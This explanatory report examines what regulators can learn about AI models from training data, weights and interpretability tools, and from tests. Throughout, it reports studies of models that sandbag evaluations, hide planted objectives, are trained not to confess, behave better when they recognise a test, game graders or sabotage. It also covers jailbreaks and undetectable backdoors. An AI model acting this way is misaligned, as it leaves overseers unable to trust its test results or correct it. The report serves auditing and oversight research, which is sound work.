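The student model often shares the teacher model's preferences. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. A preference for wolves is harmless, but researchers have also passed on misaligned behaviour this way. This transfer matters because developers often train models on the output of other models.

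Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. When they removed the ones the student had seen in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They got the effect while training all the weights of a small model. They also got it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had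 seen their data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

If this holds for larger models, a regulator could learn more from knowing which model generated the data than from reading the data. A filing could name that model in one line.

Tang and colleagues also tried to locate the signal. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers and built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. This random data still carried 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. At least part of the signal was therefore in the statistics of the whole dataset, and an inspector could read every line of the data without finding a suspicious one.

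*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that removing training material because of what it says may not be enough to keep a trait out of a model, and notes that traits can survive a faithful paraphrase of the data. Traits can also pass between models without text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model picked up a trait from the scores that a judge model gave its answers, without seeing a word from the judge. A copy of the training text alone would not include those scores.

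Researchers can sometimes recover the hidden trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make the model most likely to produce the numbers in the dataset. Their method first adjusts a numerical stand-in for an instruction, then asks the model to put it into words. In 18 of 20 attempts, the resulting instruction named the right animal. They also had another language model propose instructions based on examples from the data and the scores of its earlier proposals, but it never named the animal in 20 attempts.

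The comparison matters to a regulator because the method that worked needed white-box access. It uses the model's internal calculations to predict what the model would learn from the data. In this experiment, the data alone was not enough, even in full and with an AI model to read it.

### Tracing an output back to the data

A regulator might start with a bad output and ask which training examples led to it, instead of predicting behaviour from the data. Researchers call this approach data attribution. In principle, one could remove an example, train the model again and see whether the output changes, but testing a million examples this way would mean training the model a million times.

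A cheaper method uses the gradients that guide training. If an output and a training example have similar gradients, then training on the example also makes the output more likely. The simplest score multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results:

influence ≈ g(output) · g(example)

If a model has two weights and the output's gradient is (2, −1), a training example with the gradient (3, −1) scores 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, so it pushed the model towards the output. Another with the gradient (−1, 2) scores 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −4, so it pushed the model away from it.

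A more accurate version takes into account that changing one weight alters the effect of changing the others:

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

H is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight. Karpathy's tiny program has 4,192 weights, so its table has about 17.6 million entries. For a model with a billion weights, the table would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate the table or leave it out.

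Even the simple score takes a lot of computation, because each example's gradient contains one number for every weight. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) left out the Hessian, compressed the gradients and used only the last four blocks of the model, which made it possible to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. At that rate, a billion examples would take about six weeks, which a government could afford, though a larger model would take longer. A related method works on models with 70 billion weights.

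Comparing gradients traces harmful behavior to training data with mixed accuracy. Reddy and colleagues took two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one correctly scored higher 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for the other, compared with 50% by chance.

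The first result is impressive, since insecure code and advice to rob a bank have no words in common. The second is little better than chance. Reddy and colleagues designed their scores only to rank examples, so a high score doesn't prove that a particular document caused a particular answer. An investigator could use the ranking to decide what to read, but a court would probably want stronger evidence.

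Attribution can also help before training. Reddy and colleagues scored the examples in a popular fine-tuning dataset against a collection of unsafe answers and removed the highest-scoring fifth. Models trained on the remainder were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack designed to make them answer harmful requests. This worked better than having an AI model judge the examples. Most of the removed examples looked harmless, and they included arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing.

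This method is the closest anyone has come to predicting a model's future behaviour from its training data at scale. But it requires examples of the harm in advance, so a regulator can't use it to predict behaviour that nobody has thought of. It also requires the model's weights to calculate the gradients.

### What access to data can settle

Many of regulators' questions are about the data itself. Access works very well for these, provided the company hands over the data it actually used. The difficulty of verifying this is part of what *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* calls the "enforcement gap."

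Provenance is the clearest example of what training data reveals. Under China's national standard, in CSET's translation, the assessor checks the licences of at least 10% of a company's open-source datasets. For data the company collected itself, the assessor draws at least 1,000 items to see whether the company recorded when and where it got them, and checks 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection. The assessor also looks for a valid contract for purchased data and a record of users' permission for data from users. Most of these checks require no knowledge of neural networks.

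The source of training data can also decide a copyright case. Kochetkov describes a 2025 ruling in which a US court held that Anthropic's training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies in its central library was not. The court needed to know where the books came from, but not what the model had learned from them. Another US court rejected a fair-use defence that year, so the law is still unsettled. Authors can't inspect a company's data, and in the EU the public summary is their only routine source of information. An official with full access could look up a particular book for them.

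An official can also search the training data for personal information, such as a name or anything in the format of a passport number, and ask what permission the company had to use it. A search will miss people the text describes without naming, but it would be far more informative than a statement that the data "includes personal information".

Random samples are good for detecting gross imbalance. From a sample of 4,000 CVs, an inspector can estimate the share from women to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the share is 10%, the inspector has good reason to test how the model treats women, which the share alone doesn't show, and to ask what the company did to compensate for the imbalance.

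Access to the training data also helps a regulator interpret test results, because a high score means less if the model trained on the test questions. An official with full access can search the data for those questions before relying on the score.

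## What model weights and interpretability tools add

No filing regime described so far routinely collects a model's weights. The closest is the right of some EU certification bodies to access them as a last resort, which doesn't apply yet. A regulator with the weights, the code and enough chips could run the model and ask it a million questions without the company seeing any of them.

### The case against black-box audits

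Casper and colleagues set out the main arguments for giving auditors white-box access. Nobody can try every prompt, so an auditor who can only send questions has to guess which ones matter and tends to miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Good answers may also just mean that the company prepared the model for the questions.

With the weights, an auditor can attack the model more efficiently. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, but an auditor can keep the weights fixed and calculate gradients for the input to find which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. Casper and colleagues note that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on models with public weights, then trying the results on the closed models.

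An auditor can also fine-tune the model to find out what it could do without its safety training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training.

Finally, an auditor can use interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity. Suppose the auditor suspects that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. The auditor can find examples of this by asking the chatbot questions, but can't establish that it never happens. If the model's internal activity contained no trace of the user's politics, even after the user had mentioned them, that would be much better evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics.

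That example is hypothetical. Casper and colleagues described interpretability methods as imperfect, and white-box access as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. In 2024 they had little evidence on whether auditors who have the weights reach better conclusions, and although there is now quite a lot, it is mixed.

### Probes

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. Most interpretability tools analyze these activations.

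A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To make one that detects lies, researchers collect activations from a large number of true and false answers, label them, and fit a formula like this:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁ and a₂ are activations, and the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the probe learned w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0. Activations of (3, 1) would score 5 and look like a lie, while (1, 4) would score −2 and look honest. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the probe still combines them into a single score.

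Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

Some recent results with probes are very good. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 rows of data and tested them on SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents attempt to sabotage a task. The probes beat the other monitors on two of the three largest models. On one of these, Kimi K3, the best probe designs scored 0.98 and the weakest 0.89. The paper also used probes to detect politically motivated falsehoods from models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on sensitive questions.

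The main danger is that a probe learns something that merely correlates with lying. If all its training examples come from a model that is answering honestly, "this statement is true" and "this is what the model is about to say" coincide, and the probe may learn the second. If it does, its scores reverse when the model starts to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports scores near zero for probes trained only on compliant answers, meaning they got nearly every comparison backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive answers scored 1.000. The paper also cites an average score of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), even though nobody had trained those models to fool the probe. Training on mixed answers is therefore a fix, but the auditor needs examples of the model lying to use it.

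A probe that works on one kind of deception may also miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a single all-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the probe was matched to the type of deception. The researchers chose the best match after seeing the results, but an auditor would have to know in advance which type of deception to look for.

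### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only what someone has already thought to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to list whatever a model represents without choosing the concepts in advance, and first applied them to language models in 2023.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery trained on the activations of the first. It takes the activations for one token and rewrites them as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. During training it minimises:

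loss = (original activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The first part rewards an accurate copy and the second a short list, so a larger λ makes the list shorter and the copy less accurate. Afterwards, a language model typically reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "regulatory frameworks". The auditor gets a list of these labels for each token.

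The lists are long and noisy, and the labels are only a language model's guesses. A feature may also be active during a bad answer without contributing to it.

Two newer tools put activations into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what that model's goal is. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in free-form text. Their output is much easier to read than a list of features, but it can still be wrong, and the auditor has to test the model to check it.

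### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't show how the model got from the question to the answer. Researchers try to show this with circuit tracing, a method from 2025 that works on one prompt at a time. They replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation built from features, run the prompt through it, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram of these contributions. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the diagram might show "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together producing "Austin".

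A diagram like this covers one prompt, so a regulator can't tell from it what the model will do with the next. It also describes the approximation, which may work differently from the model.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested circuit tracing alongside other tools. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Each rule depended on one to four of ten pieces of information. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output, then had to predict other decisions by that model.

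Zhong and colleagues had taught some of the models to explain their rule truthfully. Asking these models for their reasons worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each piece of information, raised the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

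Zhong and colleagues think this is because most of the tools mainly reveal what information is available to the model, such as the car's colour and price, and not which piece decides the answer. They also used an automated system to search for better methods. It ran 78 experiments in about a day and found only modest improvements.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A company that updates a model usually still has the old one. Model diffing compares the two versions to find out what changed. The simplest way is to subtract:

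change = weights after − weights before

Comparing a large model's weights before and after fine-tuning gives billions of numbers. But fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour tends to shift the weights in a few consistent directions, so most of the numbers can be ignored. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest direction in each table of changes, which should make the added behaviour stand out. The method did substantially better than earlier ones on some models with planted behaviours, but barely beat the baseline on harder models.

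The same paper describes a second method, which compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next word and exaggerates the differences. This brings out words that the update made more likely but that the model would still rarely write. The method performed about as well as the first, and it also works without the original model if the auditor has a suitable substitute. The paper calls this a black-box method, but it requires the model's word probabilities, which a chatbot's users don't normally see.

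Model diffing would fit quite well into a filing system. Chinese companies already have to report changes to their algorithms, and a regulator that also received the weights each time could use it to look for changes the company hadn't mentioned. But the method can't find a behaviour that was in both versions, and it may work less well on real updates, which usually change many things at once.

### Auditing games

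Researchers test these tools with auditing games. One team trains a model with a secret flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what the flaw is.

In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's secret objective was to score well with the automated graders used in its training, even where they rewarded odd behavior. Four teams looked for this objective. The three that had both the weights and the training data found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and carefully designed prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and failed.

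Casper and colleagues would have predicted this result. But the winning teams had both the weights and the data, which the losing team lacked, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to their success.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often fixated on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one attempt, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to success.

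Anthropic also built two agents that focus on testing behaviour. One designs tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read many transcripts to identify them. Anthropic cautions that it used the hidden-objective game to develop its first agent as well as to test it, so the 13% and 42% may overstate that agent's performance.

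*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test, which matters to regulators because a dangerous model could pass for a harmless one. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave a team of investigators five models, two of which were sandbagging. Some of the other models had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion.

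The investigators had the weights throughout. In the first phase they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
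| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than chance. After up to 160 hours of work in the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Fine-tuning was much more useful. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The investigators ran out of time to try this on the one test where Oak was underperforming, but Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have revealed the underperformance. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove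 sandbagging.

A regulator may not need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers briefly train a model on a test before measuring its abilities, which should remove any sandbagging even if no one has detected it. This is probably the best experimental support for Casper and colleagues' position, since fine-tuning counts as white-box access. Fine-tuning also doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's activations.

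### AuditBench

A few games can't show which tools work best. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models with hidden behaviours from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The 14 behaviours they used include deferring to users even when they are wrong, having a secret geopolitical loyalty, and giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess when asked, which produced 56 models in total. The models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time before this last step and about 2% of the time after the more effective method.

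An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. At the end of each, it could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Type of tool | What the investigator had in addition to chat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only (1 set) | Nothing | Succeeded about 37% of the time |
| Simple black-box tools (4 sets) | Writing the start of the model's answer; having the model write the user's messages; having it continue plain text; a standard set of probing conversations | Less effective than the automated versions |
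| Automated black-box tools (3 sets) | The first three of these, with a second AI model generating many varied prompts | The best two succeeded more than 50% of the time |
| White-box tools (5 sets) | Sparse autoencoders; activation oracles; the logit lens; two kinds of steering | Mixed, and helpful mainly on easier models |

The logit lens converts activations from an earlier layer into the words the model seems likely to output. Steering means adding numbers to the activations to push the model towards a trait such as honesty.

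One of the two best tools had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers had seen many of their messages in training, so it produced lines such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". When the investigator sent it similar messages, it responded with effusive praise, which showed the investigator what triggered the behavior.

This needs only black-box access, but a normal chat app doesn't allow it because it always has the model reply as the assistant. A regulator with an ordinary test account, like those Chinese companies supply, would probably have to ask the company for control over the whole prompt.

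Activation oracles were the best of the white-box tools. On one group of easier models, they raised the investigator's success rate at detecting a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped detect the same behaviour by listing features such as "AI governance and oversight", which gave the investigator a subject to ask about. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points, and most lowered it.

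Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. It often did, but the investigator still reached the wrong conclusion. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give several reasons for it. Investigators used a good tool five or ten times, then went back to chatting with the model. They also wasted time on false leads, since steering a model towards honesty sometimes produced confessions to things the model hadn't done. And they sometimes had relevant evidence but didn't think of the right explanation. For example, one model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming, but the investigators kept asking general questions about code.

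AuditBench casts doubt on the assumption that seeing more of a model means understanding it better. But it tests only part of Casper and colleagues' case, because none of its 13 sets of tools included fine-tuning or gradient-based attacks. The best black-box tools failed in nearly half of the investigations, even with ten guesses allowed, so they would also leave a regulator far from certain.

### Planted and natural behaviours

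In all these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviour that the investigators were looking for. This meant the findings could be checked against a known answer, but real models develop unwanted behaviour in less controlled ways.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent flag anything unexpected. The agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a simple random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function had inputs named "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

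Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A second agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than by reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and three predictor models. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on improving the prompts and settings, but this didn't help.

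The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

The agent could only read activations in this test, so the results don't cover methods that alter them. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, which suggests that planted behaviours are easier to read. Editing the prompt needs only black-box access, and a full investigation cost one or two dollars. A regulator that wanted to know why Gemma got the range wrong would do better to experiment with the prompt than to examine the activations.

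Planting a behaviour in a model can also make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many models had lost general abilities when behaviours were planted in them. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models using a method that does less damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, the logit lens tended to work better on models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So damage to the models may explain some of the disappointing results in *Pando*.

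Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted more realistic flaws in medical models, such as a tendency to give Asian patients lower doses. An AI investigator again had more success with models that had stayed closer to the original.

It is therefore hard to say how these success rates would carry over to a commercial model. Nobody has a large collection of hidden behaviours that arose naturally to test the tools on.

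### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools may not be enough against a developer who is determined to cheat. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If the tester has only black-box access, the result applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories. If the tester also has the weights and training data, it applies only to some types of model that are much simpler than a chatbot.

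The theorem means that a regulator can't promise to find every backdoor by testing, however good the tests become, though it doesn't imply that real models contain such backdoors. Having the weights weakens this result but doesn't eliminate it.

An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power than the developer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an investigator with the weights can work out the rule that triggers a backdoor planted this way, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If training on those examples could teach the rule to the attacker's model, it can also teach the rule to the investigator's model.

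Kaneko's result would help a regulator block a known backdoor but not discover an unknown one, because the investigator must first have examples of inputs that trigger it.

### Whether a regulator could act on the results

Suppose a regulator has the weights of a hiring model, and a sparse autoencoder shows that a feature for women's colleges is active whenever the model gives a low score. That isn't enough to fine anyone, since the feature might not affect the score. But the regulator could then give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name of the college. Consistent differences in the scores would be good evidence of discrimination, and the company could repeat the test itself. Anthropic's agent investigated the bottled water in much the same way. Current tools are good enough for this because they only have to suggest what to test, and the finding rests on the model's behavior.

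Even with model weights and interpretability tools, a regulator can't conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour because its investigators didn't find any. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had the weights and still recommended a model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests).

Optimists can reply that these experiments are unfairly hard because they use models trained specifically to fool the auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models that would sabotage the company but weren't trained to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and didn't wrongly accuse either of the two harmless models. The researchers think this suggests the audit would notice if a current Claude model were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

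This is reassuring about glaring, unconcealed failures, though five models is a small sample. It is less reassuring about models that conceal what they are doing, and a regulator would most need the weights for those models.

The AI investigator in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger one might make better use of the same evidence and close the tool-to-agent gap, at least for planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues used much stronger models, but the tools still didn't help them to predict natural behaviours.

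For now, a regulator would probably gain most from being able to control the whole prompt and fine-tune the model. The company could allow both without handing over the weights, much as OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5.

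## How a filing can be checked

A filing is the company's own account of its system. It can mislead a regulator if it is false, incomplete or out of date, or if it describes a different version from the one people are using.

A filing can go out of date without anyone lying. In 2022 the British government published an entry in its algorithm register for DARAT, a tool to help police officers in Hampshire and the Thames Valley grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise to complete an impact assessment before the police start using the tool. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 nobody had added the assessment or recorded that the police had put the tool on hold, which the researchers knew only from other sources. Public bodies write these entries themselves, no official reviews them, and there is no penalty for neglecting them.

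Version mismatches happen too. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published, and 11 services didn't match. A mismatch needn't mean fraud, since companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, but a test of the original model may not hold for the compressed one. A regulator with the filed weights could run the same comparison on a chatbot.

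The same problem arises after important updates, when China's national standard for generative AI, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has companies reassess their own models in-house.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose an official asks a chatbot 2,000 questions and every answer is acceptable. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result like this is:

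(1 − p)^2,000

If an official tests a chatbot on 2,000 questions drawn at random from real use and finds no bad answers, the official can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.15%, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions.) For a chatbot with a billion uses a day, that would still allow up to 1.5 million failures daily. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the official would need about three million questions without a bad answer.

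Even this assumes the questions are independent. If an official wrote 50 questions and had software reword each one 40 times, the model would probably treat all the rewordings of a question alike. The 2,000 answers would then give little more information than 50 would, and the limit would be about 5.8%.

The questions also have to resemble what people ask. A model's results on English questions about politics are weak evidence of how it will answer medical questions in Tibetan. An average failure rate is of little use when someone is trying to make the model fail, because that person will keep looking for a prompt that works and can then share it with everyone else.

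A pass mark of 90%, like China's, allows far more failures. The test questions are deliberately risky, while most users ask for recipes and help with emails, so the 10% allowance doesn't apply to all answers. But if 1% of a billion daily uses resembled the test questions, a chatbot that barely passed could give a million bad answers a day.

Some models that should fail will also pass by luck. A model that gets 11% of such questions wrong has about a one in six chance of passing a 1,000-question test. If the company can submit the same model five times, with new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 60%. A regulator can deal with this by counting failed attempts as well as the successful one.

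Stopping companies from preparing for the test is harder. The State Administration for Market Regulation wants companies to update their question banks at least once a month, which makes training a model on a fixed list less useful, but the companies still write the questions themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less only during the test. Language models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, and if they then behave better, the results will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use.

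*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the person wanted a practical task done or was measuring the model's performance. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing would get 0.5), and the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Those companies have since released stronger models.

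The researchers asked the models directly, which may have made the models notice clues they would otherwise have ignored. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would recognise unprompted, provided the models answered honestly.

A regulator cares more about whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour.

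The newest models may cheat less when they are told they are being tested. In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. On this task, an official who announced the test would have seen only about a fifth as much cheating from Fable 5.2 as an ordinary user would. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

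In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

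Chinese regulators test chatbots by questioning them, so they also have reason to worry about models that detect tests. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding came from the lab Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

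Officials can't count on a model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights. The internal activity of all six distinguished tests from real conversations, but on questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed. The questions that looked most test-like in a model's internal activity weren't reliably the ones where it mentioned being tested.

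Test results can also be unreliable when a model's output often mentions that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment for this reason. A regulator with a legal deadline might not be able to decline.

### Replaying real conversations

Officials could avoid some of these problems by using real conversations instead of writing test questions. OpenAI tried this on four releases of its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

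1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove anything that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another AI model count how many replies contain each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After the release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The new model suspected it was being tested about as rarely in these replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The forecast rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the cases where the researchers could compare the two methods, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared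 with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

"Calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the researchers had predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7). Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

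A company could state in advance how often it expects each kind of failure, and the regulator could check the figure against real use a few months later. A forecast of 2 cases per 100,000 would be much better than a description such as "the model has safeguards against deception", which an official couldn't prove wrong by measurement.

The regulator might not need the company's records to make its own forecast. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of conversations gave weaker but still useful predictions. The regulator would, however, need real conversations to check the forecast afterwards. The method also misses very rare failures. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, or 30,000 out of a billion replies a day.

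### Proving which model is running

A good test result is of little use if the public gets a different model from the one tested. A cryptographic hash can help by turning the model's file into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from it. A company could therefore include the fingerprint in a filing without revealing the model, and an inspector in the company's data centre could check that the weights in use have the same fingerprint.

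A zero-knowledge proof would let the regulator check from a distance. It is a way of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and here the statement would be "weights with this fingerprint produced this answer". Roughly, the company's software turns the model's arithmetic into equations, and the regulator's software tests them at a random point. Suppose a company claims that:

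(x + 2)(x + 3) = x² + 6x + 6

At x = 10, the left side is 156 and the right side is 166, so the claim is false. The two sides agree only at x = 0, so this false claim would pass only if the regulator picked 0. Real proofs use a number from an extremely large range and include further steps to hide the weights.

The regulator can check a proof quickly, but the company needs a lot of computing power to produce it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving a billion answers a day is not feasible.

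The regulator might need to check only a sample of answers. Suppose a company secretly used a different model for 5% of its answers, and the regulator picked 100 recorded answers at random and demanded proof that the disclosed model produced each one. The chance that the sample would contain no answers from the other model is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For this to work, the company would have to commit to its records before it knew which answers the regulator would pick.

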